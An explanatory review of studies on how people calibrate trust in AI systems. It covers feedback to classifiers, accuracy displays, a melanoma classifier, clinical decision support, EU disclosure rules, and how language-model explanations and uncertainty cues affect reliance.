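### Memorable errors or matters of opinion

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between faces and text to how subjective the feedback was. Correcting a box fixes an obvious error, while editing a list of words feels more like making the classifier match one's own judgment, which people tend to enjoy. In support, they cite earlier studies in which people preferred recommendation systems they could adjust to their own taste.

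The experiment with hockey and baseball emails doesn't fit this explanation well. Choosing the most useful words in an email is also a matter of opinion, yet doing so lowered perceived accuracy with the weaker classifier. Correcting a label is objective, since an email is about one sport or the other, but it raised trust without significantly lowering perceived accuracy.

Memorable errors can explain the face and text results without appealing to subjectivity. In the face experiments, only mistakes required extra work. In the text experiments, people rated or edited words whether the classifier had got a passage right or wrong, so the work did not single out the mistakes. Correcting a label in the email experiment took only a click, which may be why it did no harm.

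But the lower ratings from people who chose words are hard to reconcile with this explanation too, because those people chose three words for every email, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Being asked for such detailed help may suggest to people that the classifier knows very little. They would soon lose that impression if it was right on 18 of 20 emails, which would explain why ratings of the stronger classifier did not fall. None of these experiments tested this possibility or checked which errors people remembered.

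People's estimates also drifted when they corrected nothing, so neither explanation attributes the drift to correcting. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes gradually lowered people's opinion of the face detector, while people reading the text classifier's words gradually came to accept its reasoning. These readers probably did not just overlook its mistakes, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed to recognise at least 75% of them, and few people failed.

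The tasks also differed in whether people saw an explanation, as Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge. The words gave a reason for each label, while the boxes were only the detector's answer. A better test would keep the photographs and vary one thing at a time. For example, some people could adjust a box on every photograph, which would spread the work evenly over right and wrong results. If the penalty disappeared, memory would explain it better than objectivity, because the task would be as objective as before.

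### Measuring accuracy while the model changes

People in the face and text experiments perceived trends in accuracy that did not exist. Showing them the measured accuracy after each round might have corrected this impression. But a program that estimated its accuracy by counting how often users accepted its predictions would often show the wrong number.

One reason is that active learning selects difficult cases. Suppose a model is right on 660 of 750 clear cases and on 140 of 250 doubtful ones. Its overall accuracy is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. If the user labels only the doubtful cases, they see a model that is right 56% of the time.

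The people who taught Ghai and colleagues' income models had a similar experience. The advanced models were about 80% accurate on held-out test data, but people who saw their predictions agreed with only 56% to 60% of them. They had agreed with 58% to 63% of the beginner models' predictions, although those models reached only 64% accuracy by the end. As a model improves, the program keeps selecting cases that are still hard for the model, so the user may see no progress.

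Impressions formed this way can last. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) had 605 people check a simulated classifier's labels on 25 pictures of dogs, supposedly to train it, and then review its labels on 25 more. Everyone's second set had the same mix of clear and doubtful pictures.

| Pictures during training | Labels changed afterwards | Trust in each label (1 to 7) |
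|---|---|---|
| Only low confidence | 22% | 5.2 |
| Random mixture | 17% | 5.7 |
| Only high confidence | 11% | 5.9 |

People changed about as many labels when the mixture was ordered from low to high confidence, or the reverse, as when the order was random. Iuzzolino and colleagues treat the loss of trust after low-confidence pictures as a harm and recommend mixing in higher-confidence ones. That is good advice if the aim is a fair impression, but more trust isn't always better. The classifier's average confidence was between 71% and 82%, depending on the breeds, and its labels were right about that often, so roughly one label in four or five should have been wrong. People who had seen only high-confidence pictures changed about one in nine, which suggests they trusted the classifier too much.

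A display can avoid this distortion by measuring accuracy on a random sample of cases, separate from the ones chosen for teaching. It must also keep that sample out of training. If a user corrects 20 emails and the program retrains on them, a display that counts those emails could show 100% accuracy. Scoring each prediction before the user corrects it avoids this inflation, but the score then describes the model before retraining, and it is still too low if the program picked the hard cases.

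Small samples also make accuracy hard to measure. The face detector's 24 correct results out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 63% to 90%. A real detector that never changed could easily score 22 in one round and 26 in the next, and users shown "73%" and then "87%" would have reason to believe it had improved. To detect a rise from 80% to 85% four times out of five, a developer would need about 900 fresh test cases for each version. Testing both versions on the same cases takes fewer, because only the cases on which their results differ matter. The display should give a range with the accuracy figure and avoid announcing a change that could be due to chance.

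Reusing one test set creates a further bias. If users keep the changes that raise measured accuracy and undo the rest, they select for luck as well as quality. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, each truly 80% accurate, on the same 100 cases. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best of the ten would score about 86% on average. Real versions share most of their errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but it grows with the number of attempts. A second test set that nobody consults until the adjustments are finished gives an unbiased final figure.

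In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had healthcare experts improve a model that predicts diabetes, with 70 people in one study and 30 in another. The experts could drop attributes, exclude patients outside a chosen range, or let the program repair suspected faults in the training data. After each retraining, a dashboard showed the model's overall accuracy and how much it had changed since the previous version. It also showed explanations of the training data, of the model, or of both, and experts who saw both kinds improved the model most.

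Every dashboard included the accuracy figure, so the comparison shows which explanations help alongside it but not whether the figure itself helped. The figure can also mislead when experts use the controls to change the training data. For example, an expert might exclude patients over 80. If the program also removed them from the test data, accuracy could rise because the patients who were hardest to predict were gone, even though the model had become worse for the oldest people it was meant to serve. The change in accuracy since the last version is meaningful only if both versions are tested on the same patients.

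## A skin-lesion classifier introduced with good, bad and distorted examples

Unlike people who correct a classifier, someone who photographs a mole and gets a cancer risk from an app usually can't see when it is wrong, so they depend more on what the app's makers tell them beforehand. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing people a classifier's weaknesses in advance would make their trust better match its actual performance.

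The study took place in October 2025 with 418 people in the UK. They were selected to match the population by sex and region, although two-thirds had a university degree. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected trust to be best calibrated among people who had seen the classifier's limitations, and they expected calibration to improve as people saw more cases.

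### Two scores and a heat map

Each participant judged 15 cases on a fixed screen with a close-up photograph of a skin lesion, a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. The screen came from an interactive program described in *SkinSplain* (Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues, 2025). The program used a neural network trained to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. On pictures held out from training, the network gave a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen mole about 95% of the time.

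The melanoma score ran from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning a higher predicted likelihood of cancer. The heat map marked the pixels that had most influenced this score, and a human expert's outline showed where the lesion was. If the marked pixels lay outside the outline, the network had probably based its prediction on something other than the lesion. For example, Katzke and colleagues cite a finding that a surgeon's ink marks can change a network's prediction, because such marks often appeared next to malignant lesions in the training pictures.

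The reliability score, also from 0 to 100, was meant to show whether a picture was of a kind familiar to the network. Each layer of a neural network turns the picture into a new list of numbers. For each layer, the program finds the training pictures whose lists are most similar to that of the new picture, and measures how consistent these neighbours are from layer to layer.

The standard version of this method counts the neighbours whose known diagnosis differs from the network's prediction. Suppose the program looks up ten neighbours in each of five layers, and the network predicts a harmless mole. If 47 of the 50 neighbours were moles, the prediction fits what the network learned in training. If only 26 were, the picture resembles moles in some layers and melanomas in others, and the prediction deserves more caution. Katzke and colleagues use a variant that they describe only in words.

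The reliability score measures how well a case fits the training data, so a score of 11 doesn't mean that the prediction has an 11% chance of being right. It can conflict with the model's confidence score. In one case the melanoma score was 98 and the heat map overlapped the expert's outline by 90%, but the reliability score was 11. A user then has to decide how much to trust a prediction that looks certain and well founded when the case fits the training data poorly.

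### Five introductions and five sets of cases

Everyone learned a common checklist for suspicious moles, read a description of the classifier's overall accuracy, and had the screen explained to them. What came next depended on their group:

- no examples
- two examples on which the classifier was especially confident
- two examples on which it was especially unconfident
- one confident and one unconfident example
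- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the scores and heat map considerably, although the lesion is the same

The contrast between the groups was weaker than it appears from this list, because all participants could practise before the task by clicking through further predictions on the screen. Half of them did so at least 13 times. People in the group without examples had therefore usually seen about a dozen predictions before they rated their first case, though nobody had told them what those predictions implied.

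Ventura and colleagues also assigned each person to one of five sets of 15 cases. Every set contained a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one, a very unconfident one, and three cases in which the information on the screen conflicted. They drew the other nine at random from the held-out pictures, but required each set to include at least one missed melanoma and one false alarm. As a result, the model's accuracy varied between sets.

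This selection made the cases harder than usual. Under standard assumptions, a classifier that ranks melanomas above moles 95% of the time would correctly classify about 88% of an even mix of the two. The average accuracy in the five sets was probably nearer 70%, judging by the ratings the researchers found to match it.

For each case, participants used three sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and to estimate its accuracy. The 10% of participants who best estimated the classifier's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus. Participants also filled in a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole, both before and after the task. They didn't have to diagnose lesions or accept or reject predictions, so the study measured trust but not reliance.

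### Showing the weaknesses raised trust

The averages below, all on a scale from 0 to 100, are calculated from the coefficients that Ventura and colleagues published.

| Introduction | Trust in each prediction | Estimated accuracy | Trust in the system afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| Two confident examples | 70 | 71 | 72 |
| Two unconfident examples | 71 | 73 | 74 |
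| One of each | 71 | 73 | 76 |
| One of each and distortions | 73 | 75 | 75 |

The classifier's confidence in the examples made no significant difference. Ventura and colleagues conclude that it had no effect, but the estimated difference in case-by-case trust is uncertain by about five points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect. If anything, people who saw the examples where the classifier was least confident trusted it slightly more. The email assistant's graded examples also did not lower expectations.

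People who had seen the distortions gave ratings about six points higher for both trust and estimated accuracy than people who had seen no examples. Both differences were significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for what people knew about AI and skin cancer and how readily they trusted AI in general. A similar gap in questionnaire scores was no longer significant after the same adjustment. General readiness to trust AI predicted the questionnaire score much better than the introduction did.

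Surprisingly, a warning raised trust. Perhaps people took it as a sign of honesty. They may also have concluded that the classifier fails only on blurred or badly lit photographs, and that they could trust it on the undistorted pictures in the task. The study did not test either explanation.

The distortions may not have caused the increase, because the group that saw them had also seen a confident and an unconfident example, while the comparison group had seen no examples. The better comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of examples without distortions. These two groups differed by only about two points in trust (p = 0.42) and three in estimated accuracy (p = 0.19). The distortion group did give higher accuracy estimates than people who had seen two confident examples, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether this difference remained significant after the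 adjustment.

A rise of six points improves calibration only if people trusted the classifier too little before. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and each of six benchmarks, among them the classifier's overall accuracy and its accuracy, precision and recall on the set a person had seen. After the adjustment, the distortion group and the group without examples differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The researchers call their first hypothesis partly confirmed, which seems generous because whether the introduction helped depends on the benchmark, and the study doesn't establish which one people's ratings should have matched.

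### Why the case sets seemed to matter so much

The set of cases appeared to affect calibration far more than the introduction did. The table shows how much of the variation each explains, with calibration figures averaged over the six benchmarks.

| | Case set | Added by the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in each prediction | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Trust in the system | 0.2% | 2.4% |
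| Calibration of trust in each prediction | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Calibration of estimated accuracy | 33.1% | 3.1% |
| Calibration of trust in the system | 12.4% | 1.5% |

The large calibration figures don't support Ventura and colleagues' inference that participants noticed how good the predictions in their set were, because the figures would be large even if nobody had noticed. If everyone gave an average rating of 75 regardless of their set, people who saw 9 correct predictions out of 15 (60%) would be 15 points too high, and people who saw 12 (80%) would be 5 points too low. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration even though it influenced no ratings. If people's ratings had instead matched the accuracy of their set perfectly, the difference would be zero in every set, and the set would explain none of the variation.

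The choice of benchmarks adds to the problem. Recall is the share of melanomas that the classifier catches, and a set of 15 cases contains few melanomas. If a set has five, one more miss lowers recall by 20 percentage points. Recall therefore varies by chance from set to set, and so does everyone's distance from it. Consistent with this, the case set explained more than the average share of the variation when the benchmark was recall or the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

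The first rows of the table are better evidence that people responded to what they saw. In those rows, the set explains 6% to 7% of the variation in case-by-case ratings, only slightly more than the introduction adds. But people may not have been responding to accuracy. They would probably trust a set more if it had higher reliability scores or more sensible-looking heat maps, whether or not its predictions were right.

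### Fifteen cases without answers

Trust fell slightly during the task, by about 0.2 points per case or roughly three points in all (p = 0.007). When Ventura and colleagues added the introduction to the analysis, the decline was no longer significant (p = 0.13), and they concluded that experience did not explain it. But the slight decline may well be real, because the estimate was still 0.2 points per case. The estimate was less certain because the new analysis allowed each group its own trend, so it described only one group of about 80 people.

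A decline in trust doesn't show whether calibration got better or worse. The researchers tried to model calibration from case to case, but the models did not give reliable results. Their conclusion that calibration did not develop with experience therefore rests on finding no sign of improvement, without a working test for it.

Improvement would have been surprising in any case, because participants couldn't reliably judge the classifier's accuracy. They saw 15 predictions but never found out which were correct, and a short lesson about asymmetry and borders doesn't enable a layperson to recognise a melanoma. In Li and Steyvers's dot experiment, people learned to correct an overconfident AI within 50 trials, but they saw the answer after every one. Real users of a skin app are more like Ventura and colleagues' participants, since they may wait weeks for a doctor's opinion or never ask for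 one.

### Reading a trust rating as a percentage

All these results depend on comparing a trust rating with a percentage of correct predictions. This comparison is reasonable for estimated accuracy, which is also a percentage.

Trust has no such unit. A person might rate their trust in a prediction at 70 out of 100 because they think it is probably right, want a second opinion, or feel that 70 is a polite mark. The questionnaire average after the task was 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 5, which becomes 72% if the bottom of the scale counts as zero and 78% if the score is divided by five. Neither conversion is more correct, but people who used a 75% accurate classifier would count as undertrusting it under the first and overtrusting it under the second.

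Participants barely distinguished the three sliders. Their trust in a prediction correlated at 0.93 with how trustworthy they found it and at 0.87 with how accurate they thought it was. The average was 70 for trust and trustworthiness combined and 72 for estimated accuracy. This could support the method, since people seem to have used the trust slider as if it asked for a probability. But they may just have moved three neighbouring sliders to about the same place to finish the task faster, and the bonus gave them a reason to think about accuracy each time.

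Average case-by-case trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the cases people had seen in any of the five groups. This could reflect good calibration, but Ventura and colleagues warn that the match may be chance, and 70 is a common answer on a scale that runs to 100.

The published analysis also pools each person's ratings, so it doesn't show whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones. One person's ratings typically varied by about 24 points from case to case, while people's averages differed from each other by only about 9, so participants evidently found some predictions much more believable than others. The data are public, and someone could still check whether a low reliability score made people doubt the wrong predictions in particular.

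The study also can't show what effect the stated accuracy or the kind of screen had, because every group read the overall accuracy figure and saw the same kind of screen. Ventura and colleagues note only that people's ratings did not simply repeat the figure they had been given.

### Clinicians who can read the scan themselves

A professional can compare a classifier's output with their own reading of the picture, which should make a warning more useful. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 28 clinicians in the United States, most of them radiologists, who judged whether breast ultrasound scans were healthy or showed a benign or malignant tumour. They worked through five rounds of ten scans, the first without help. The second round added the diagnosis of an AI that was 81% accurate, and the third added its probability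 for each of the three diagnoses. In the fourth, the AI also marked the location of a suspected tumour, and in the fifth it distinguished areas of higher and lower confidence.

For each scan with AI advice, the clinicians rated their trust in the AI and their agreement with it. They entered their own diagnosis only if they disagreed. Rezaeian and colleagues counted the AI's confidence as high if its top probability was at least 90%, and compared high-confidence scans with those in the round that showed no probabilities.

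| | No probabilities shown | Change with low confidence | Change with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (up to 5) | 3.03 | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.17) |
| Agreement (up to 5) | 3.22 | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.12) |
| Time per scan | | +50% (p = 0.009) | −5% (p = 0.82) |

Low confidence made the clinicians a little more doubtful and much slower, which is sensible if they used the extra time to look again. High confidence had no significant effect on trust, although the paper's abstract says it raised trust substantially.

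The abstract also says that high confidence led to overreliance and made diagnoses less accurate. Accuracy reportedly fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence, a drop reported as not significant (p = 0.675). These results can hardly both be right. They imply that the first drop is known to within about 0.6 points and the second only to within about 21, although both come from the same clinicians and similar scans. If the two p-values were swapped, the margins become almost equal, at about 3.7 points each. The significant drop would then belong to the low-confidence scans, where both the AI and the clinicians would be expected to do worse. Alternatively, the drops themselves may have been swapped, which would make the harm from high confidence larger than reported. Until someone checks the data, the study is poor evidence for or against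 overreliance.

The clinicians all did the rounds in the same order, so practice and tiredness could explain some of the differences between rounds. The AI also tends to give less certain predictions for scans that are hard to read. Clinicians might have been slower and less trusting on those scans even if they never looked at the probability.

None of the explanations added to the bare diagnosis significantly changed how mentally demanding the clinicians found the task. Their stress rose by 0.4 points on a five-point scale when the AI began to mark tumours, but the increase was about half as large and not significant in the final round, which had the most detailed markings.

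*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a study closer to the skin app, in which clinicians diagnosed melanoma with an AI that gave explanations with its diagnoses. The clinicians' accuracy did not improve in general. Those with the most experience using the skin microscope may have benefited, but there were too few of them to tell. If the benefit is real, it would fit the idea that an explanation helps most when the reader knows enough to question it.

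### What European law requires providers to declare

Makers of such systems will soon have to disclose much of this in the European Union. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. *Article 15* requires providers to state a system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under *Article 13*, the instructions must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must state how the system performs for specific groups of people, and where applicable, they must help users interpret its output.

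Blur and poor lighting are foreseeable circumstances for a skin app, so demonstrating their effects is a vivid way to give the information Article 13 requires. In the experiment, people who saw the distortion demonstration trusted the classifier slightly more than people who saw no examples. A provider could therefore fully meet the duty without making anyone more cautious. The instructions are also meant for deployers, the organisations and professionals who use a system in their work, so a hospital's patients may never see them.

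These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The later date covers most medical devices with AI, according to *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The regulation also lets the Commission limit the duties where product law already gives equal protection.

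*EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a Commission proposal to exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission later applies specific ones to them. If the proposal passes in that form, medical device law will mainly determine what the maker of a skin-lesion classifier must say about its accuracy.

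## Puzzles and exam questions answered by language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain any answer in ordinary sentences, without the extra software the skin-lesion classifier needed to produce its heat map and reliability score. Its explanations are just as fluent when the answer is wrong. An explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, but a reader can still check whether the argument holds.

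### Explanations against a confidence score

Before language models became common assistants, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a weakness in the evidence for explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In the experiments they listed, including those on hotel reviews and incomes, the model alone was more accurate than people with its help, so an explanation could improve decisions simply by persuading people to follow the model. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly would improve people's accuracy little.

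In one study, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its prediction and confidence score. Most also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights reached 88%. No explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone did in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people less accurate when the model was wrong. On book reviews, it made them about five points more accurate in those cases, perhaps because most people could spot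 the mistakes themselves.

Bansal and colleagues also added an argument for the model's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the model's low-confidence predictions, but their final answers did not improve significantly.

### The answer first, then the explanation

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In their first study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing which of eight candidates filled the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes. The students first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, and could revise their own answer after each. The explanation was either a rationale written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles. The screen showed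 the AI's past accuracy as about 76%.

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People's accuracy rose significantly only after they saw the model's answer, and their confidence rose significantly only after they read its explanation. The explanations therefore made people more confident without making them significantly more accurate.

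The students finished far below 76%, but they should not necessarily have accepted every answer they disagreed with. Percentages in the paper's appendix imply that the AI was right in about 108 of 206 cases (52%) where a student's first answer differed from the AI's. A model is usually right less often in disagreements than it is overall, because disagreements exclude the easy cases that everyone gets right. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a user is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. The model is then right in only 63% of their disagreements. The user should still follow the model when they disagree, but with less confidence than its 80% accuracy suggests.

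### More information about the same answer

In the next study, 100 students each solved ten harder puzzles, in five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the others saw an AI that was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues counted how often people followed a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one, meaning that they rejected it and also picked the right option. With the model right 60% of the time, these two rates give an exact version of the earlier formula for final accuracy:

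$$\text{final accuracy} = 0.6 \times \text{right answers followed} + 0.4 \times \text{wrong answers corrected}$$

People working alone were right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with an AI were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. Accuracy was not significantly higher with a written rationale, a heat map or the model's probability for each option than with the answer alone.

People may have reached these averages in different ways. Those shown the rationale followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones, while those shown the probabilities followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The variation in correction rates across the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers had to choose puzzles separately for each AI to get six right answers and four wrong ones, so differences between the puzzles may have contributed to these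 differences.

People did not use all the useful information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its most probable option led the next by more than ten percentage points, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. Accepting more of the AI's right answers would have added 11.5 points, and correcting fewer of its wrong ones would have subtracted 2.5. This calculation uses only 20 people's answers to ten puzzles, so the rule may do less well elsewhere.

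### A written rationale that improved decisions

The third study gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on six and wrong on four.

| Shown to each group of 20 | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
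| Answer and language model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's rationale raised people's final accuracy by 24 percentage points over the answer alone. Of those points, 16 came from following more of the right answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 came from correcting more of the wrong ones (0.4 × 20). Hotel-review heatmaps, by contrast, had made people follow wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. People who saw the rationale were the only group more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

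The advantage in overall accuracy was significant, but the evidence on corrections is weaker. Each correction rate comes from 80 answers to only four questions. Participants corrected 38 of 80 with the rationale and 22 of 80 with the answer alone. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy. Two different measures are unlikely to produce identical results, so one is probably a copying error. No group worked without AI, so it is unclear whether the answer alone helped.

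### Reasons a reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer, and that in most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. For example, a chart of a borrower's attributes cannot show whether the borrower will repay. But an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. If a rationale relies on a claim that all of a town's doctors signed a petition, the reader can check the passage and find that the word was "most".

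A rationale for a visual puzzle is harder to check because the reader has to translate sentences about shapes back into a picture, which Cohen and colleagues suggest is one reason the results differed. The puzzle rationales may also have been worse, since Claude had trouble counting shapes and the researchers sometimes had to give it the counts. The probabilities differed too, with DCNet often spreading them over several options and ChatGPT-5 often assigning a very high one to a wrong answer. The two studies differed in all of these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

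People did much worse with the experts' explanations than with ChatGPT-5's, although both were in words. The experts' explanations, taken from the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, included a supporting argument even for each wrong option. The prompt for ChatGPT-5 asked for a comment on every option, so people who read its explanations may have seen reasons against the wrong answer as well as for it.

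*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested that idea on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished school but mostly could not solve the problems. They saw eight AI answers, half of them correct, and judged whether each was right.

| Shown with the answer (25 people each) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
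|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full text of the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The researchers conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning merely persuaded them. Their figures support the claim about the arguments better than the claim about the reasoning. The full reasoning text made people accept more right answers without making them accept more wrong ones, so it helped them tell the two apart just as well as the arguments did. Each rate comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

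People rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, even though another model wrote it afterwards. They rated the full reasoning text least helpful.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the reasoning. The researchers then used language models as judges to compare seven other models on five sets of questions. The more accurate models tended to give reasoning that was less useful for judging their answers, mainly when those answers were wrong. This may be partly unavoidable, since a stronger model's remaining errors tend to be on harder questions. The language model judges agreed only moderately with the students.

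### Longer explanations and matched wording

Most people using a language model see its words but no confidence score. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well those words convey the model's uncertainty in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants estimated the probability that an AI's answers to exam or trivia questions were right.

To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 75% to 78% for the models' internal scores, but only 59% to 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. On the exam questions, these people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

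The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident after reading long explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54%, against 57% for the shortest). Longer explanations can make a model seem more accurate without helping users recognize when it is wrong.

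The same experiment varied whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of its internal score. People responded strongly to these phrases. To simulate an assistant that expresses its doubts accurately, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the score. In these judgements, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

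However, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Similarly, in income prediction, confidence scores had helped people choose when to rely on the model but had not made them more accurate. Most participants didn't know the exam subjects. When they replaced the AI's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they replaced were right 39% of the time.

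### Uncertainty about answers, steps and words

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some much less certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of marking this uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight medical questions each, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

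| Uncertainty marked on | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

Marking individual words significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about six points whether its answer was right or wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so these changes cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Agreement may have increased because a model can be almost certain which word comes next even in a false statement, so a text with few marks looks reliable.

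People who saw uncertainty marked on each step checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But the marks may not be reliable enough for that, because the model estimated its own uncertainty, and such estimates are often overconfident.

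The displays in the experiment differed in more than their level of detail. The word marks were a red heatmap based on each word's probability, while the steps appeared as a diagram with scores the model had given itself. Either the source of the scores or their appearance could have caused the differences in results.

### Evidence beside the verdict

An assistant could also explain why it is uncertain. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review a language model's verdicts on eight public claims, such as whether a windmill can ever repay the energy spent on building it. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two documents the model had used to reach its verdict. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read what made the model more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. People then chose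 whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts (p = 0.16), although people said they used both kinds of written explanation to decide. They used 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. As in Cau and Spano's loan applications, some scores made little sense as probabilities, such as the "31% certainty" with which the model judged the windmill claim false.

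People named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Putting the text on the same screen probably made checking easier. But written explanations partly replaced checking, as 83% of people opened every document without an explanation and 55% to 57% did with one.

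Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the verdicts. This is plausible, because people used correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. People also faced no penalty for choosing more research, which would make caution easier than it is at work.

Other studies of sources give mixed results. In the large experiment that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites, source citations and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to supporting evidence. The 26 participants, who tried both this interface and a simpler one, trusted the language model significantly less with the evidence display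 (d = 0.44), but their reliance did not change significantly. Some had little time to edit the answers, which may have limited the effect of lower trust on their behavior.

### Warnings about particular risks

The most common statement about a chatbot's accuracy is a line under the conversation saying that AI can make mistakes, with no number given. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people using chatbots for health information would benefit from more detail. In a preregistered experiment with 500 adults, 116 saw only the general line. The other 384 read a series of cards, each naming a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how language models produce such errors.

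Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 with the cards and 3.13 without them (d = −0.45), and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Adding the explanation of how errors arise had no clear further effect (p = 0.07). People's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

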